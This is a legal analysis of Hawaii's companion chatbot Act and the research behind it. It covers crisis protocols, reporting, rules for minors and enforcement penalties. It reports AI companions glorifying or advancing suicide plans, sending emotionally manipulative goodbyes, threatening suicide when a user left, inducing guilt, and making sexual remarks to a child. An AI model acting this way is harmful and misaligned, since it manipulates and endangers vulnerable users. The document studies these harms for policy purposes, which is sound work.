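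The companion apps became more dangerous when the character moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. Of 240 planning conversations with these apps, 170 included at least one reply that glorified or normalized suicide, moved the plan forward or gave harmful instructions. The general assistants varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 harmful instances per conversation, while Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, about the same as Replika.

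The study has several weaknesses. Its characters came from Singapore and some of the language was local, so the apps might respond differently to users in Hawaii. The researchers deliberately included a Character.AI character who was a bully. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the conversations. Six experts reviewed the scoring definitions, but the researchers did not compare the model's scores with human ones in their validation. These problems could change the exact figures but are unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 5 and 83 percent.

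Teenagers may hint at suicide without mentioning it, and chatbots often miss the hints. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with users aged 13 to 17, based on situations that clinicians wrote. The chatbots failed 43.3 percent of the applicable safety criteria. When the researchers told them that the user was a teenager and that safety came first, the failure rate fell to 24.9 percent. But it stayed at 52 percent for responding to indirect signs of suicide risk and near 75 percent for responding to self-harm.

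These rates make the chatbots look worse than they would in a typical conversation, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a situation. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers sounded real. The result is still a warning for Hawaii, because a protocol is of little use if the companion does not recognize that a crisis has begun.

A model can recognize a crisis and still not respond as clinicians want. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations, each with a checklist that clinicians had revised. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 percent of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4 percent. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians wanted it to take to connect the user with help.

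In a sample of 200 of those responses, 94.5 percent still offered some route to human help, so many would probably meet Hawaii's referral duty even though they fell short of what the clinicians wanted. The tests suggest that the duty could make the most difference on dedicated companion apps, which often give no referral. General assistants almost always give one already, and most are probably outside the Act.

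### Companions that act as therapists or pass as human

The January bill barred only explicit claims that a chatbot was designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care, and only if the operator acted knowingly or intentionally. The Act has neither limit, so the state does not have to prove what the operator knew.

Companies could still argue over who caused a statement. Character.AI hosts tens of millions of characters that users created, and Liao and colleagues tested one that acted as a therapist. That character produced at least five harmful instances in 92.5 percent of conversations, the highest rate of any chatbot in the study. If a user had created such a character, the company could argue that the user caused the character to claim to be a professional. The state could respond that the company's software generated every word and that the company chose to let characters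 call themselves therapists.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to keep a companion from passing as human when a user "is seeking or receiving crisis intervention services". The Act defines crisis intervention as communication meant to give immediate support to a user who mentions or expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The companion's own reply can fit that definition, so the duty probably begins as soon as a user raises either subject with it, not only when the user contacts a hotline.

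The duty covers only impressions that the companion is human. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, a user who had disclosed suicidal thoughts declined outside help, and Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." A companion in Hawaii could send the same message without claiming to be a person, even if the message made the user less likely to call anyone.

### The missing duty to prevent suicide content

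In February, the Senate removed the duty to prevent suicide and self-harm content from the January bill, as Google had asked. But the final Act requires operators to report each year on their protocols "to prohibit" responses that promote suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. An operator with no such protocol could apparently meet this requirement by reporting that it has none.

The response protocol fills part of this gap. It must include a referral but is "not limited to" one, so the state could argue that a protocol that lets a companion praise a suicide plan is not a genuine protocol for responding to suicidal users. The legislature's report on the final draft gives this argument some support, because it still listed protocols "to prevent the production of suicidal ideations" among the bill's purposes more than two months after senators had removed that duty.

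The argument against is stronger. The protocol only has to contain a referral, and courts are usually reluctant to restore a duty that legislators considered and deleted. The protocol also covers only responses to "user prompts" about suicide or self-harm. It would not apply if a lonely user wrote about losing a job and the companion suggested that they could die together.

The State Council on Mental Health seems to have believed that the bill still covered this. In March, after the deletion, the council called safeguards against harmful suicide-related responses "important baseline protections" in testimony filed with Hayashi's.

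The conference committee made the gap more obvious by adding a duty to prevent encouragement of violence against others. An operator must now take reasonable measures to stop a companion from urging a teenager to attack a classmate, but the Act has no equivalent clause about urging the teenager to commit suicide. Adding the words "or to the user" to the violence clause would have covered the most serious cases. Other laws may still apply when a companion encourages suicide.

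The violence duty is narrow too. It covers only "serious bodily injury", a term from Hawaii's penal code, so a companion that encouraged a user to slap someone would probably not violate it. It also applies only to what the companion generates. If a user describes a plan to hurt an ex-girlfriend, the operator does not have to detect the threat, refer the user to anyone or warn her. Detection is possible, since Verily's filter has a category for violence toward others. Saltz and Leibowicz cite OpenAI's August 2025 policy, which says the company may report imminent threats against others to the police after human review.

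### The annual report

The yearly report that operators must file from 2028 goes to the Behavioral Health Administration, part of the state Department of Health. It must include:

- the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year
- its protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to" users' messages about suicidal ideation or self-harm
- its protocols to prohibit responses that promote suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm

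The word "remove" is odd here, because deleting a suicidal person's message would not obviously help them. Health officials are probably better qualified than consumer protection lawyers to judge whether a protocol is sound. But the Act does not require the officials to publish the reports, check them or pass them on to anyone who could act, and it sets no penalty specifically for a poor protocol.

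Reports may not include names or other personal information about users, a sensible protection for people who have told a chatbot that they want to die. But the Act also says that a report may include "only the information listed", so operators cannot add how many users they have, how many people received referrals or how many referrals were false alarms, even though these totals would identify nobody.

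Without those figures, the referral count is almost meaningless. A count of 50,000 could come from a large app with few users in danger, a small app with many, or a detector that mistakes song lyrics for signs of a crisis. In the worked example, the same detector made 9,473 referrals when 1,500 users were at risk, and fewer than one in six of those referrals were correct. A company could reduce its count by detecting crises more accurately or by ignoring more of them.

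The count also depends on what the operator treats as one referral. The Act does not specify whether a banner that stays on the screen for ten messages counts once or ten times. Repeated referrals create a similar problem. Based on the audit by Nepal and colleagues, a chatbot that repeated referrals as often as Gemini 3.7 Flash would make about 10,900 across 1,000 of the audit's conversations, before the change of subject. One like Claude Opus 5.5 would make about 1,000, even though the users disclosed the same things.

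The Act also does not limit the count of referrals to users in Hawaii. One operator might report only its referrals in the state while another reports its worldwide total, and the Administration could not tell from the numbers alone which it had received.

Reviewing a random sample of conversations would reveal much more. In the audit of Ash, clinicians read 600 conversations, found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and confirmed that the chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six. An operator could publish a similar audit separately, but the Act does not require one.

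## What companion chatbots may not do with minors

The Act sets four further rules for an operator that knows, or is reasonably certain, that a user is under eighteen.

| Rule | What the operator must do | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Not give points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals | Applies only if the operator intends to increase use |
| Leaving | Not allow the companion to generate outputs "to discourage disengagement" | No mention of the operator's intent or of reasonable measures |
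| Sexual content | Keep the companion from producing sexually explicit images, urging sexual conduct or sexually objectifying the user | Reasonable measures |
| Family tools | Make tools available to manage screen time and account settings | Unqualified, but families need not use them |

These differences affect how an operator can defend itself. An operator that gives a fourteen-year-old coins at random can dispute its motive, and one whose companion makes a sexual remark to her can point to its filters. On a literal reading, neither defense works if the companion begs her to stay.

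### Rewards at unpredictable intervals

Random rewards hold attention because they leave no good moment to stop. Suppose an app gives a user 50 coins after every tenth message. A user who has just received the coins knows that the next nine messages will earn nothing, so this is a natural point to leave. Now suppose that each message has a one-in-ten chance of earning the coins. The average reward is the same, but the next message is always as likely to earn coins as any other. A run of messages without coins does not show that the rewards have ended either, since ten messages in a row will earn nothing about 35 percent of the time. Psychologists call this a variable-ratio schedule, and slot machines use one too. In experiments, animals and people tend to keep going longer after the rewards stop if the earlier rewards came at random than if they came every time.

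*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five popular companion apps as they stood in November 2025. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day. Hawaii's rule allows this because a daily reward is predictable. Linky also had slot machine games, which the rule probably covers, and a game in which users spent the currency to draw cards of varying rarity. The rule's literal wording might not cover the card game, because every draw produces a card, so the interval between rewards is predictable even though their value is not.

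The same distinction applies to messages. A chatbot may tell a minor "Here are your 10 coins for today" but not "Surprise, you won 50 coins! Keep chatting for another chance." The second sentence of the prohibited message is good evidence of intent. Without a sentence like that, the state might need internal documents to prove intent, such as records of a company test measuring how much longer users stayed when the coins came at random.

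Google told House members that the bill banned "gamification", which it described as giving points or similar rewards to encourage engagement. But the bill bans such rewards only when they come at unpredictable intervals, which makes the ban much narrower than Google's description. The rule will probably change little for most companion apps. Of the five that Rauh and colleagues examined, only Linky had explicit gambling mechanisms. An unexpected declaration of love from a chatbot might hold a teenager's attention better than coins, but it is hard to call it a reward similar to points.

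### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The rule on leaving addresses a common practice among companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by having a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each app. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply.

On the five commercial entertainment and companionship apps, 37.4 percent of replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Companion apps can evidently let users leave without manipulating them, so complying with Hawaii's rule is technically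 possible, though avoiding every lapse is harder.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive a randomly assigned reply. The last column of the table shows how Hawaii's rule would apply to each message if the user were a known minor.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent | Does it break the rule? |
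|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | No |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | Yes |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | Probably |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | Probably |
| "No, you're not going", while grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | Yes |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | Arguably |

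People stayed about six times as long after the last message as after a neutral goodbye, but that was only 82 extra seconds. They spent much of the extra chat trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message, and in 75.4 percent of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment did not.

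De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test of the "one more thing" message with a representative sample of 1,160 US adults and again found that it kept people chatting longer. It made no difference whether they had already chatted for five minutes or fifteen. The participants were all adults whom the researchers had told to say goodbye, so the experiments do not show how teenagers would respond to a companion chatbot they have used for months.

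Other teams have since found similar messages, though they did not repeat the experiment. When Rauh and colleagues told Nomi that they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, it replied, "Wait, please don't go!" For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. When one woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion, it threatened to kill itself.

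### What counts as discouraging someone from leaving

The message that worked best at keeping users from leaving, in which the companion says it has one more thing to tell them, is also the hardest to prohibit. It does not ask the user to stay, and the companion may sometimes have something useful to add. If the companion has nothing to add, the message only delays the user, and the state would have a good case.

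Users might not complain about such messages. In another experiment, people who saw the "one more thing" reply were no more inclined to quit the app than those who saw a neutral one, although they rated it as more manipulative. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. Recognizing it seems to help. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (HBS AI Institute, 2026) reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

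The Act does not define "disengagement". The term clearly covers ending a chat and probably covers deleting the app, but it is less clear whether it covers spending time with other people. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent a notification asking why she was with a person "and not me right now". A court could find that this discouraged disengagement, because the message was a complaint about time she spent away from the companion.

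A friendly "See you tomorrow!" should be allowed, since it accepts that the user is leaving. An operator could screen for clearer violations with a checklist like the one in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark that has an AI model look for cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence and similar hooks. But the checklist also counts "Come back anytime" as a hook, so a companion could score badly and still comply with Hawaii's rule.

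The phrase "outputs to discourage disengagement" could mean any outputs that discourage leaving, or only those intended to do so. The second reading would bring back some of the difficulty of proving intent that the rule otherwise seems to avoid.

Under the broader reading, the Act could prohibit a helpful reply in a crisis. If a suicidal fifteen-year-old types "goodbye" and the companion replies, "Please stay with me while you call 988," the reply discourages her from leaving, but it may be what she needs. The last House draft expressly protected "safety-oriented responses intended to de-escalate harm", along with polite phrases and neutral help. The conference committee deleted that protection, and its report misleadingly described the deleted text as having allowed "manipulative engagement techniques". A court would probably not punish the reply, since the Act also requires a crisis protocol,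 but an exception would have removed the doubt.

### Sexual content

The sexual content rule covers three kinds of output. The first is visual material showing sexually explicit conduct, a term the Act defines by reference to federal law. It includes real or simulated sexual acts and lascivious displays of the genitals, but generally not a picture of a character in revealing clothes. The second is a direct statement that the user should engage in such conduct. The third is a statement that sexually objectifies the user, meaning a sexual comment about their body or appearance.

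In testimony filed alongside the Hawaii State Department of Education's, a resident named William Caron described a chatbot that had called a 12-year-old Hawaii girl "sexy" within minutes. Caron did not name the chatbot or cite a source. If the account is accurate, the remark fits the third category. The operator would still have complied with the rule if it had taken reasonable measures to prevent such remarks, but the Act does not specify what those are. A tested filter would be much better evidence of reasonable measures than a line in the terms of service.

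The most serious gap is written sexual role-play. A written scene is not visual material, and if it describes only fictional characters, it might not urge the user to do anything or comment on the user's body. The state could argue that inviting a minor to take part is a way of urging sexual conduct, but the Act requires a "direct" statement. A companion could apparently write such a scene for a user known to be fifteen without breaking this rule, although other laws might apply.

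Hawaii's rule covers only what the companion generates, but it may also be hard to tell who sent a message. On Linky, Rauh and colleagues found sexually explicit messages that could have come from either human users or AI characters.

Operators cannot rely on users to stop unwanted sexual content. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study complained that her companion turned every topic sexual and kept doing so after she objected. She was an adult, and a child would have even less chance of controlling the conversation.

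### The rules that the conference committee deleted

House drafts went further. The last one, HD3, included most of HB 1782's list of things chatbots must not do with minors, such as claiming to be sentient, suggesting romance or using techniques designed to foster emotional dependency.

Before the House added these rules, the Young People's Alliance gave legislators six examples of what SB3001 would let a chatbot tell a child. The table compares how the House rules and the final Act would treat a line from each example.

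| Message | Relevant House rule | Result under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll never let you down like people do" | Emotional dependency | Allowed, unless it discourages the user from leaving |
| "I wish I could hold your hand right now" | Romantic relationships | Allowed |
| "You can only see it if you keep talking to me" (about a gift) | Pressure to keep chatting | Probably banned |
| "I feel things deeply, just like you do" | Sentience | Allowed |
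| "Here's a special gift just for you" | Artificial rewards | Banned only if it is a reward given at unpredictable intervals to increase use |
| "You're the only person I talk to like this" | Simulated exclusivity | Allowed |

The House rules were weaker than they look in the table. They required only reasonable measures, and a chatbot could claim to be sentient if the claim came with a clear, simultaneous disclosure that it was not. The rule on manipulation covered only techniques "designed" to have the harmful effect. The Alliance had wanted it to cover techniques that "would reasonably" foster dependency, because a chatbot made extremely friendly in order to be helpful can have the same effect on a child.

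That change would have made the rule more protective but harder for companies to apply. HD3 defined emotional dependency as a pattern in which a minor develops "an excessive emotional reliance" on the service, without specifying how much is excessive. A girl who talks to a companion for an hour every night might be dependent or just having a bad month. The Attorney General's office had also raised concerns about vagueness. The definition of a romantic relationship was also an awkward fit for software, since it required an attraction that could lead to "a long-term intimate relationship".

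Vagueness is a good reason to rewrite the dependency rule, but a weaker reason to delete the provisions around it. A company can recognize "You're the only person I talk to like this" without diagnosing anyone. The Alliance had also offered legislators more concrete language from a Washington bill, which named behaviors such as simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave and encouraging minors to keep secrets from their parents. The conference committee's report doesn't explain the deletion.

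### How much the rule on leaving recovers

The rule on leaving restores most of the House ban on pressure to keep chatting, and it is stricter because it requires more than reasonable measures. It does much less about what a chatbot says before a user tries to leave. Chen and Hiniker describe companions that claimed to be real, proposed marriage and ended every turn with another question. One man told his companion he was tired of studying, and it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He had not tried to leave, so Hawaii's rule might not apply, but the message gave him a reason to feel guilty about leaving later.

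Features outside the conversation can also keep people in an app. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) attributes prolonged sessions partly to limitless topics and the ability to run several chats at once. Neither is an output that discourages leaving. An operator could remove all such outputs and still offer a fourteen-year-old a devoted virtual girlfriend at any hour.

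### Evidence on dependency among young users

In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12 percent of US teenagers said they had gotten emotional support from a chatbot, while just over half had used one for help with schoolwork. The 12 percent figure is not an estimate of dependency, since teenagers can get support from a chatbot without depending on it.

The detailed accounts of dependency come from small or self-selected groups. Chen and Hiniker's participants felt obliged to reassure their companions, and one went back to an app he had meant to quit because its characters seemed so lifelike. But the researchers recruited only people eighteen or older who were or had been in these relationships. Namvarpour and colleagues' study of teenagers found grief and guilt about leaving, but it drew on forum posts, which overrepresent people who have problems.

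Surveys produce higher figures that are harder to interpret. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study in which 76 percent of 1,000 companion users had scores on the researchers' questionnaire that indicated light to moderate dependence. Because that range includes light dependence, the figure does not show how many people had a serious problem.

At least one experiment found no effect on dependency. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people reported almost the same dependency on chatbots after friendly conversations with AI (an average score of 2.66) as after keeping a journal (2.61). This is some evidence that friendly chat doesn't quickly make people dependent, but the experiment was too small to reveal much about the minority who may be most vulnerable, and it did not test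 companions that beg users to stay.

The rule on leaving a conversation has better experimental support than a general ban on fostering dependency. Researchers have shown that certain farewell messages from chatbots keep adults chatting, but they have not shown which design features make teenagers dependent or how often this happens. Legislators could still reasonably restrict romance between chatbots and children without waiting for that evidence, just as they restrict other products for minors as a precaution.

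### Whether families use the tools

The last rule requires operators to provide tools that let users and their parents or guardians manage screen time and account settings. The conference committee's report says operators must "automatically" make these tools available, but that word is not in the Act. An operator could apparently comply by offering a daily time limit that is off by default. The Act also does not specify whether a teenager may undo a limit a parent has set.

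Some existing parental tools would not be enough. THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) describes a weekly activity report that users under eighteen could choose to send to a parent. The report gave parents information without the chat logs, but it did not let them limit screen time, and a teenager with something to hide could decline to send it.

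Experience with social media suggests that few families will use optional tools. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), which analyzed litigation documents and Meta's and TikTok's risk assessments, found that Meta had correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would not use opt-in break features. It also found that new screen-time tools reduced use by no more than 5 percent.

A company can make such a tool sound more popular than it is. Meta had claimed that about 90 percent of teenagers who used tools like Instagram's Take a Break kept them on. A former Meta data scientist testified that use was as low as 0.165 percent in internal figures, Android Authority reports. Both figures could be true, because the first counts only teenagers who had already turned the tool on.

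Parents may not know that there is any chatbot use to manage. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and Sidoti, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 parents of teenagers. Only 51 percent said their teenager used chatbots, and about four in ten had talked with their child about them, according to *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers' use of AI chatbots*.

Even active supervision may not help much. Meta's Project MYST surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found no association between parental supervision and how attentively or capably teenagers used social media, according to The American Bazaar. Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction* makes the stronger claim that time limits and similar controls have minimal impact on compulsive use. A survey is weak evidence for that claim, because parents may supervise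 most closely when a child already has a problem, which could hide a benefit.

Hawaii's Act requires no default time limit, and its break reminders are optional. Defaults would reach more families than optional tools. Under Meta's August settlement with other states, Instagram and Facebook must limit teenagers to two hours a day in total, and break prompts are now on by default every 15 minutes, according to Platformer.

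## Who enforces the Act and what a violation costs

The Attorney General and the state Office of Consumer Protection can both enforce the Act. The Act makes every violation an unfair or deceptive act under section 480-2, Hawaii's general ban on such conduct. The penalties come from chapter 480, since the Act sets none of its own.

This makes the state's job easier, because it has to prove only that an operator broke one of its duties under the Act. In an ordinary deception case, the state must prove that a company's statement or omission was material (important to consumers) and tended to mislead them. That can be hard, as in the dispute over the blood thinner Plavix. Hawaii's supreme court ordered a partial retrial in 2023 because the first judge had ruled on materiality too early, according to the Hawaiʻi First Circuit Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2024). Under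 the Act, if the operator of a companion app knows a user is fifteen and doesn't notify her that she is talking to software, it has committed a violation even if she already knew.

The Hawaii Department of the Attorney General proposed the clause that links the Act to section 480-2, according to its *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). It wanted the wording to match other sections of chapter 481B, which now contains the Act. In testimony filed alongside the Hawaii State Department of Education's testimony, the Office of Consumer Protection pointed out that it already had authority to enforce that chapter.

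### Penalties under chapter 480

The main penalty is in section 480-3.1 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, *Civil penalty*. A company that violates section 480-2 must pay $500 to $10,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Either office can sue to collect. According to a note to the section, a Hawaii appeals court required separate fines for a company and the person who owned and ran it, so the founder of a small companion app could owe a fine as well as the company.

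A court may add a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation if the conduct targets or injures someone aged 62 or older, under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Additional civil penalties for consumer frauds committed against elders*. The court must consider whether the company willfully disregarded the person's rights, whether it knew or should have known that it was targeting an elder, and how far age, illness or impaired understanding made the person more vulnerable.

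If an AI companion texts a 70-year-old widower and a reasonable person would take it for a real woman, an operator that gives no notice could owe up to $20,000 per violation. The extra penalty for violations involving older people applies only where an operator has broken a duty, so it would not help those whom the general notice rule leaves out. The extra penalty also does not cover children, who are the Act's main concern.

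Courts can also order restitution, which normally means repaying what a consumer lost. Section 487-14 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes lets the consumer office assign the restitution part of a judgment to the consumer to collect. It also lets a court award an elder an additional sum, up to the amount of the restitution. A subscriber to a companion app might recover the fees, but the family of a teenager who used a free app might get no restitution.

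Chapter 480 also provides for injunctions, court orders that can require a company to stop a practice, according to the list of its sections on Justia, a legal information site. A company that violates an injunction owes another $500 to $10,000 under section 480-15.1, the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Penalty* provision, and each day it continues to disobey a final order is a separate offense. Ignoring a final order for 30 days could therefore cost $15,000 to $300,000. A large company could easily afford that, so an injunction is useful mainly because it can force a change to the product.

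### The cap that disappeared

For much of the session, the bill had its own penalty clause. The Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 SD1* (2026) let the Attorney General recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and capped the civil penalty at $1 million per operator. The state could also seek an injunction and attorneys' fees. The Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001 HD1* (2026) kept these terms, and later House drafts gave the consumer office the same powers.

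The Hawaii State Legislature's conference committee deleted the clause, which its report describes as language that would have authorized the two offices to sue. Both offices can still sue under chapter 480, where the maximum penalty per violation is ten times higher and there is no $1 million cap. The state did lose the clause's express right to attorneys' fees.

The cap might not have protected companies anyway. HD3, the last draft to include it, also made each violation an unfair or deceptive act under section 480-2, and the cap applied only to damages awarded under the bill's own clause. The state could have argued for uncapped penalties under chapter 480 instead. A company would have replied that this made the cap pointless. Legislators settled the question in the state's favor by deleting the clause.

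Tobin of the Young People's Alliance complained about the cap in March. NetChoice (2026), the trade association, objected to an earlier draft for the opposite reason, warning that its "heavy reporting and penalty structures" could burden smaller companies. The final Act exposes those companies to much larger penalties.

### What a month of missing notices could cost

Suppose the operator of a companion app knows that 2,000 of its users in Hawaii are minors. For 30 days, the app shows them no persistent disclaimer or other notice, and each starts three sessions a day. The table compares the possible penalties, assuming actual damages are lower than the civil penalty under the old clause.

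| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Penalty under the old clause | Penalty under chapter 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day | 30 | $30,000 | $15,000 to $300,000 |
| Each user | 2,000 | $1 million (capped) | $1 million to $20 million |
| Each user on each day | 60,000 | $1 million (capped) | $30 million to $600 million |
| Each session | 180,000 | $1 million (capped) | $90 million to $1.8 billion |

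The same failure could cost $15,000 or $1.8 billion, depending mainly on how violations are counted. Under the old clause, the counting method made no difference once there were 1,000 violations. Under chapter 480, it affects the total penalty more than any other factor, including where in the range a judge sets the penalty.

### How a court might count violations

The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. Section 480-3.1 makes each day a separate violation, but that may not prevent a court from finding thousands of violations in one day.

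The Plavix case is a useful guide because the judge counted violations in two ways. Hawaii had sued Bristol-Myers Squibb and Sanofi for failing to warn that the drug worked poorly for many patients, particularly those of East Asian and Pacific Island ancestry. In May 2024, Judge James Ashford ruled that each of 834,012 prescriptions sold without the warning was a separate deceptive act, and set a penalty of $1,000 for each. He relied partly on federal cases in which courts counted each letter in a mass mailing, or each broadcast of a commercial, as a violation.

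Ashford set a daily penalty for the companies' other misconduct, which included suppressing research into the problem. The state supreme court had suggested this approach. He imposed $10,000 a day on each of the two corporate groups for about 4,100 days, or $82 million in all. The two parts of the penalty totaled about $916 million. The companies said they disagreed with the penalty and planned to appeal, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hawaiʻi court orders drug companies to pay $916 million* (2024).

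A missing chatbot notice resembles a missing drug warning, so the state could argue that each session without a notice is a separate violation. The Act supports this argument for operators that choose timed notices, because it requires one at the beginning of every session. Never adopting a suicide protocol is more like failing to do research, which suggests counting violations by the day. If a companion chatbot begs minors not to leave, the state could count each such message as a violation.

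Ashford set the amount by considering the companies' good or bad faith, the injury to the public, the profits from the violation, the state's interest in enforcing the law, and the companies' ability to pay. He also ruled that the state did not have to prove physical injury or quantify the harm. That ruling would help Hawaii in a chatbot case, because it would be very hard to show that a missing notice had injured a particular teenager.

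Small operators may find more comfort in his view that a penalty beyond a company's means would not serve justice. But a judge who counted 180,000 sessions in the example could not go below $90 million, because the statute requires at least $500 for each violation. To reach a sum that a small firm could pay, the judge would have to count something else, such as days. Judges will probably consider the total when they choose what to count.

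### The bar on private suits

The Act creates no private right to enforce its duties, and the signed text from the Hawaii State Legislature adds that nothing in it should be read "to support a private right of action under any other law". Chapter 480, by contrast, normally lets people sue, and Justia lists sections on suits by injured persons and on private class actions. Some other Hawaii laws that link to section 480-2, as the Act does, keep this right. Chapter 480F, for example, lets "aggrieved consumers" seek remedies under chapter 480, according to the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Penalties* provision.

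Tobin told legislators that families needed a direct way to hold companies accountable. He argued that state lawyers have limited resources and competing priorities, and that private suits would relieve some of the pressure on them. Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition asked why Hawaii's residents should have less protection than people in states that allow such suits. When they testified, the draft named only the Attorney General to enforce the Act. The consumer office can now enforce it too, but families still depend on one of the two offices to bring a case under the Act.

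Google and TechNet did not argue against private suits in their written testimony for the March 24 hearing, and had little reason to, since the draft already barred such suits. Businesses usually object that private suits reward lawyers for finding technical mistakes, and that companies settle weak claims because a trial costs more. They also worry that courts will interpret the same rule differently.

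These objections have some merit because the Act does not define terms such as "evidence-based" and "disengagement", and one software error could affect thousands of sessions. They are much less persuasive when a child has been hurt. Legislators could have let users sue over serious injuries and left the state to enforce the notice requirements. That would have protected companies from most technical claims without leaving injured families dependent on a government lawyer.

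### Suing under other laws

A family can still sue a companion's operator under other laws, such as negligence law. The Act expressly preserves operators' duties under those laws, so complying with the Act is not a complete defense. For example, a company could show a teenager every required notice and still lose a negligence case over what its chatbot told her.

It is less clear whether the family could cite the Act in such a case. Courts often let plaintiffs use the violation of a safety law as evidence of carelessness. The bar on using the Act to "support" a private right of action could be read broadly to exclude such evidence. It could also be read more narrowly, to mean that the Act cannot be the legal basis for a suit but can be used as evidence in a suit that has another basis. The narrower reading fits better with the clause preserving other duties and with the phrase "right of action",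 which refers to permission to sue rather than proof.

Even the narrower reading probably blocks the most obvious way for a parent to sue, which is to bring a claim under chapter 480. A parent might argue that the Act doesn't need to create a new right to sue, because every violation of it is an unfair or deceptive act and chapter 480 already lets injured people sue over such acts. But that claim would clearly use the Act to support a private right of action under another law.

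The parent has one counterargument, based on the drafting history. HD3 provided that "no person, including a consumer, may bring a private action", and specified that this overrode both section 480-2 and the clause preserving other duties. The conference committee returned to the softer wording of the earlier drafts. A court could infer that legislators wanted a weaker bar on private suits, but the inference is weak because the committee's report does not list this as a substantive change.

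A parent could avoid the problem by proving ordinary deception, without relying on the Act. For example, if a company advertised its AI companion as a licensed therapist, the parent could try to show that the claim was material and misleading.

A Hawaii mother has already sued OpenAI over her children's data, filing a proposed class action in federal court in San Francisco on October 13 (Maxwell 2026, *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children’s Data*). She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her children, aged 12 and 16, to share photos and details about their health, emotions and relationships without her consent. She blames features such as memory and follow-up questions, which resemble parts of the Act's test for a companion. But the Act has no rules on collecting children's data, so she would have needed another legal basis even if the Act allowed private suits.

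### Money for enforcement

On March 4, the Attorney General's office told senators that both enforcement offices would need more money and staff. It asked them to add appropriations to the bill and leave the amounts blank while it worked out the cost. The consumer office had already put its cost at $450,000 for a technologist, an attorney and an investigator.

The technologist would help the office's lawyers evaluate technical evidence and write targeted subpoenas. This expertise could decide a case. To prove that an operator knew a user was fourteen, for example, the state might need to check whether the companion had stored her age in its memory, and a lawyer who didn't know that such records exist might never request them.

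The Act contains no appropriation, so any money for these jobs has to come from elsewhere in the state's budget. A successful case could bring in far more than the jobs cost, since 45 violations at the maximum rate would produce $450,000 in penalties. But the state needs the staff long before it collects any penalty. In the Plavix case, three and a half years passed between the end of the first trial and the 2024 order.

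### Enforcement so far

News coverage since July 2026 reports no lawsuit by Hawaii under the Act. That is unsurprising after less than five months, and either office could be investigating a company without announcing it.

Eight states other than Hawaii sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging violations of general consumer protection laws rather than of a law like Hawaii's (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, authorities or friends what they have shared with it. OpenAI disputes the states' allegations and points to its protections for teenagers, according to Maxwell.

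Hawaii could bring a similar case under section 480-2. It would have to prove unfairness or deception, but not that ChatGPT is an AI companion. The state might also be able to use section 480-2 against a company that avoids the Act's duties to minors by deliberately not learning its users' ages. In the Plavix case, the state supreme court held that preventing risks from becoming apparent, for financial gain, offends public policy. But the drug companies had an established duty to warn patients, and a court might not find that chatbot companies have a comparable one.

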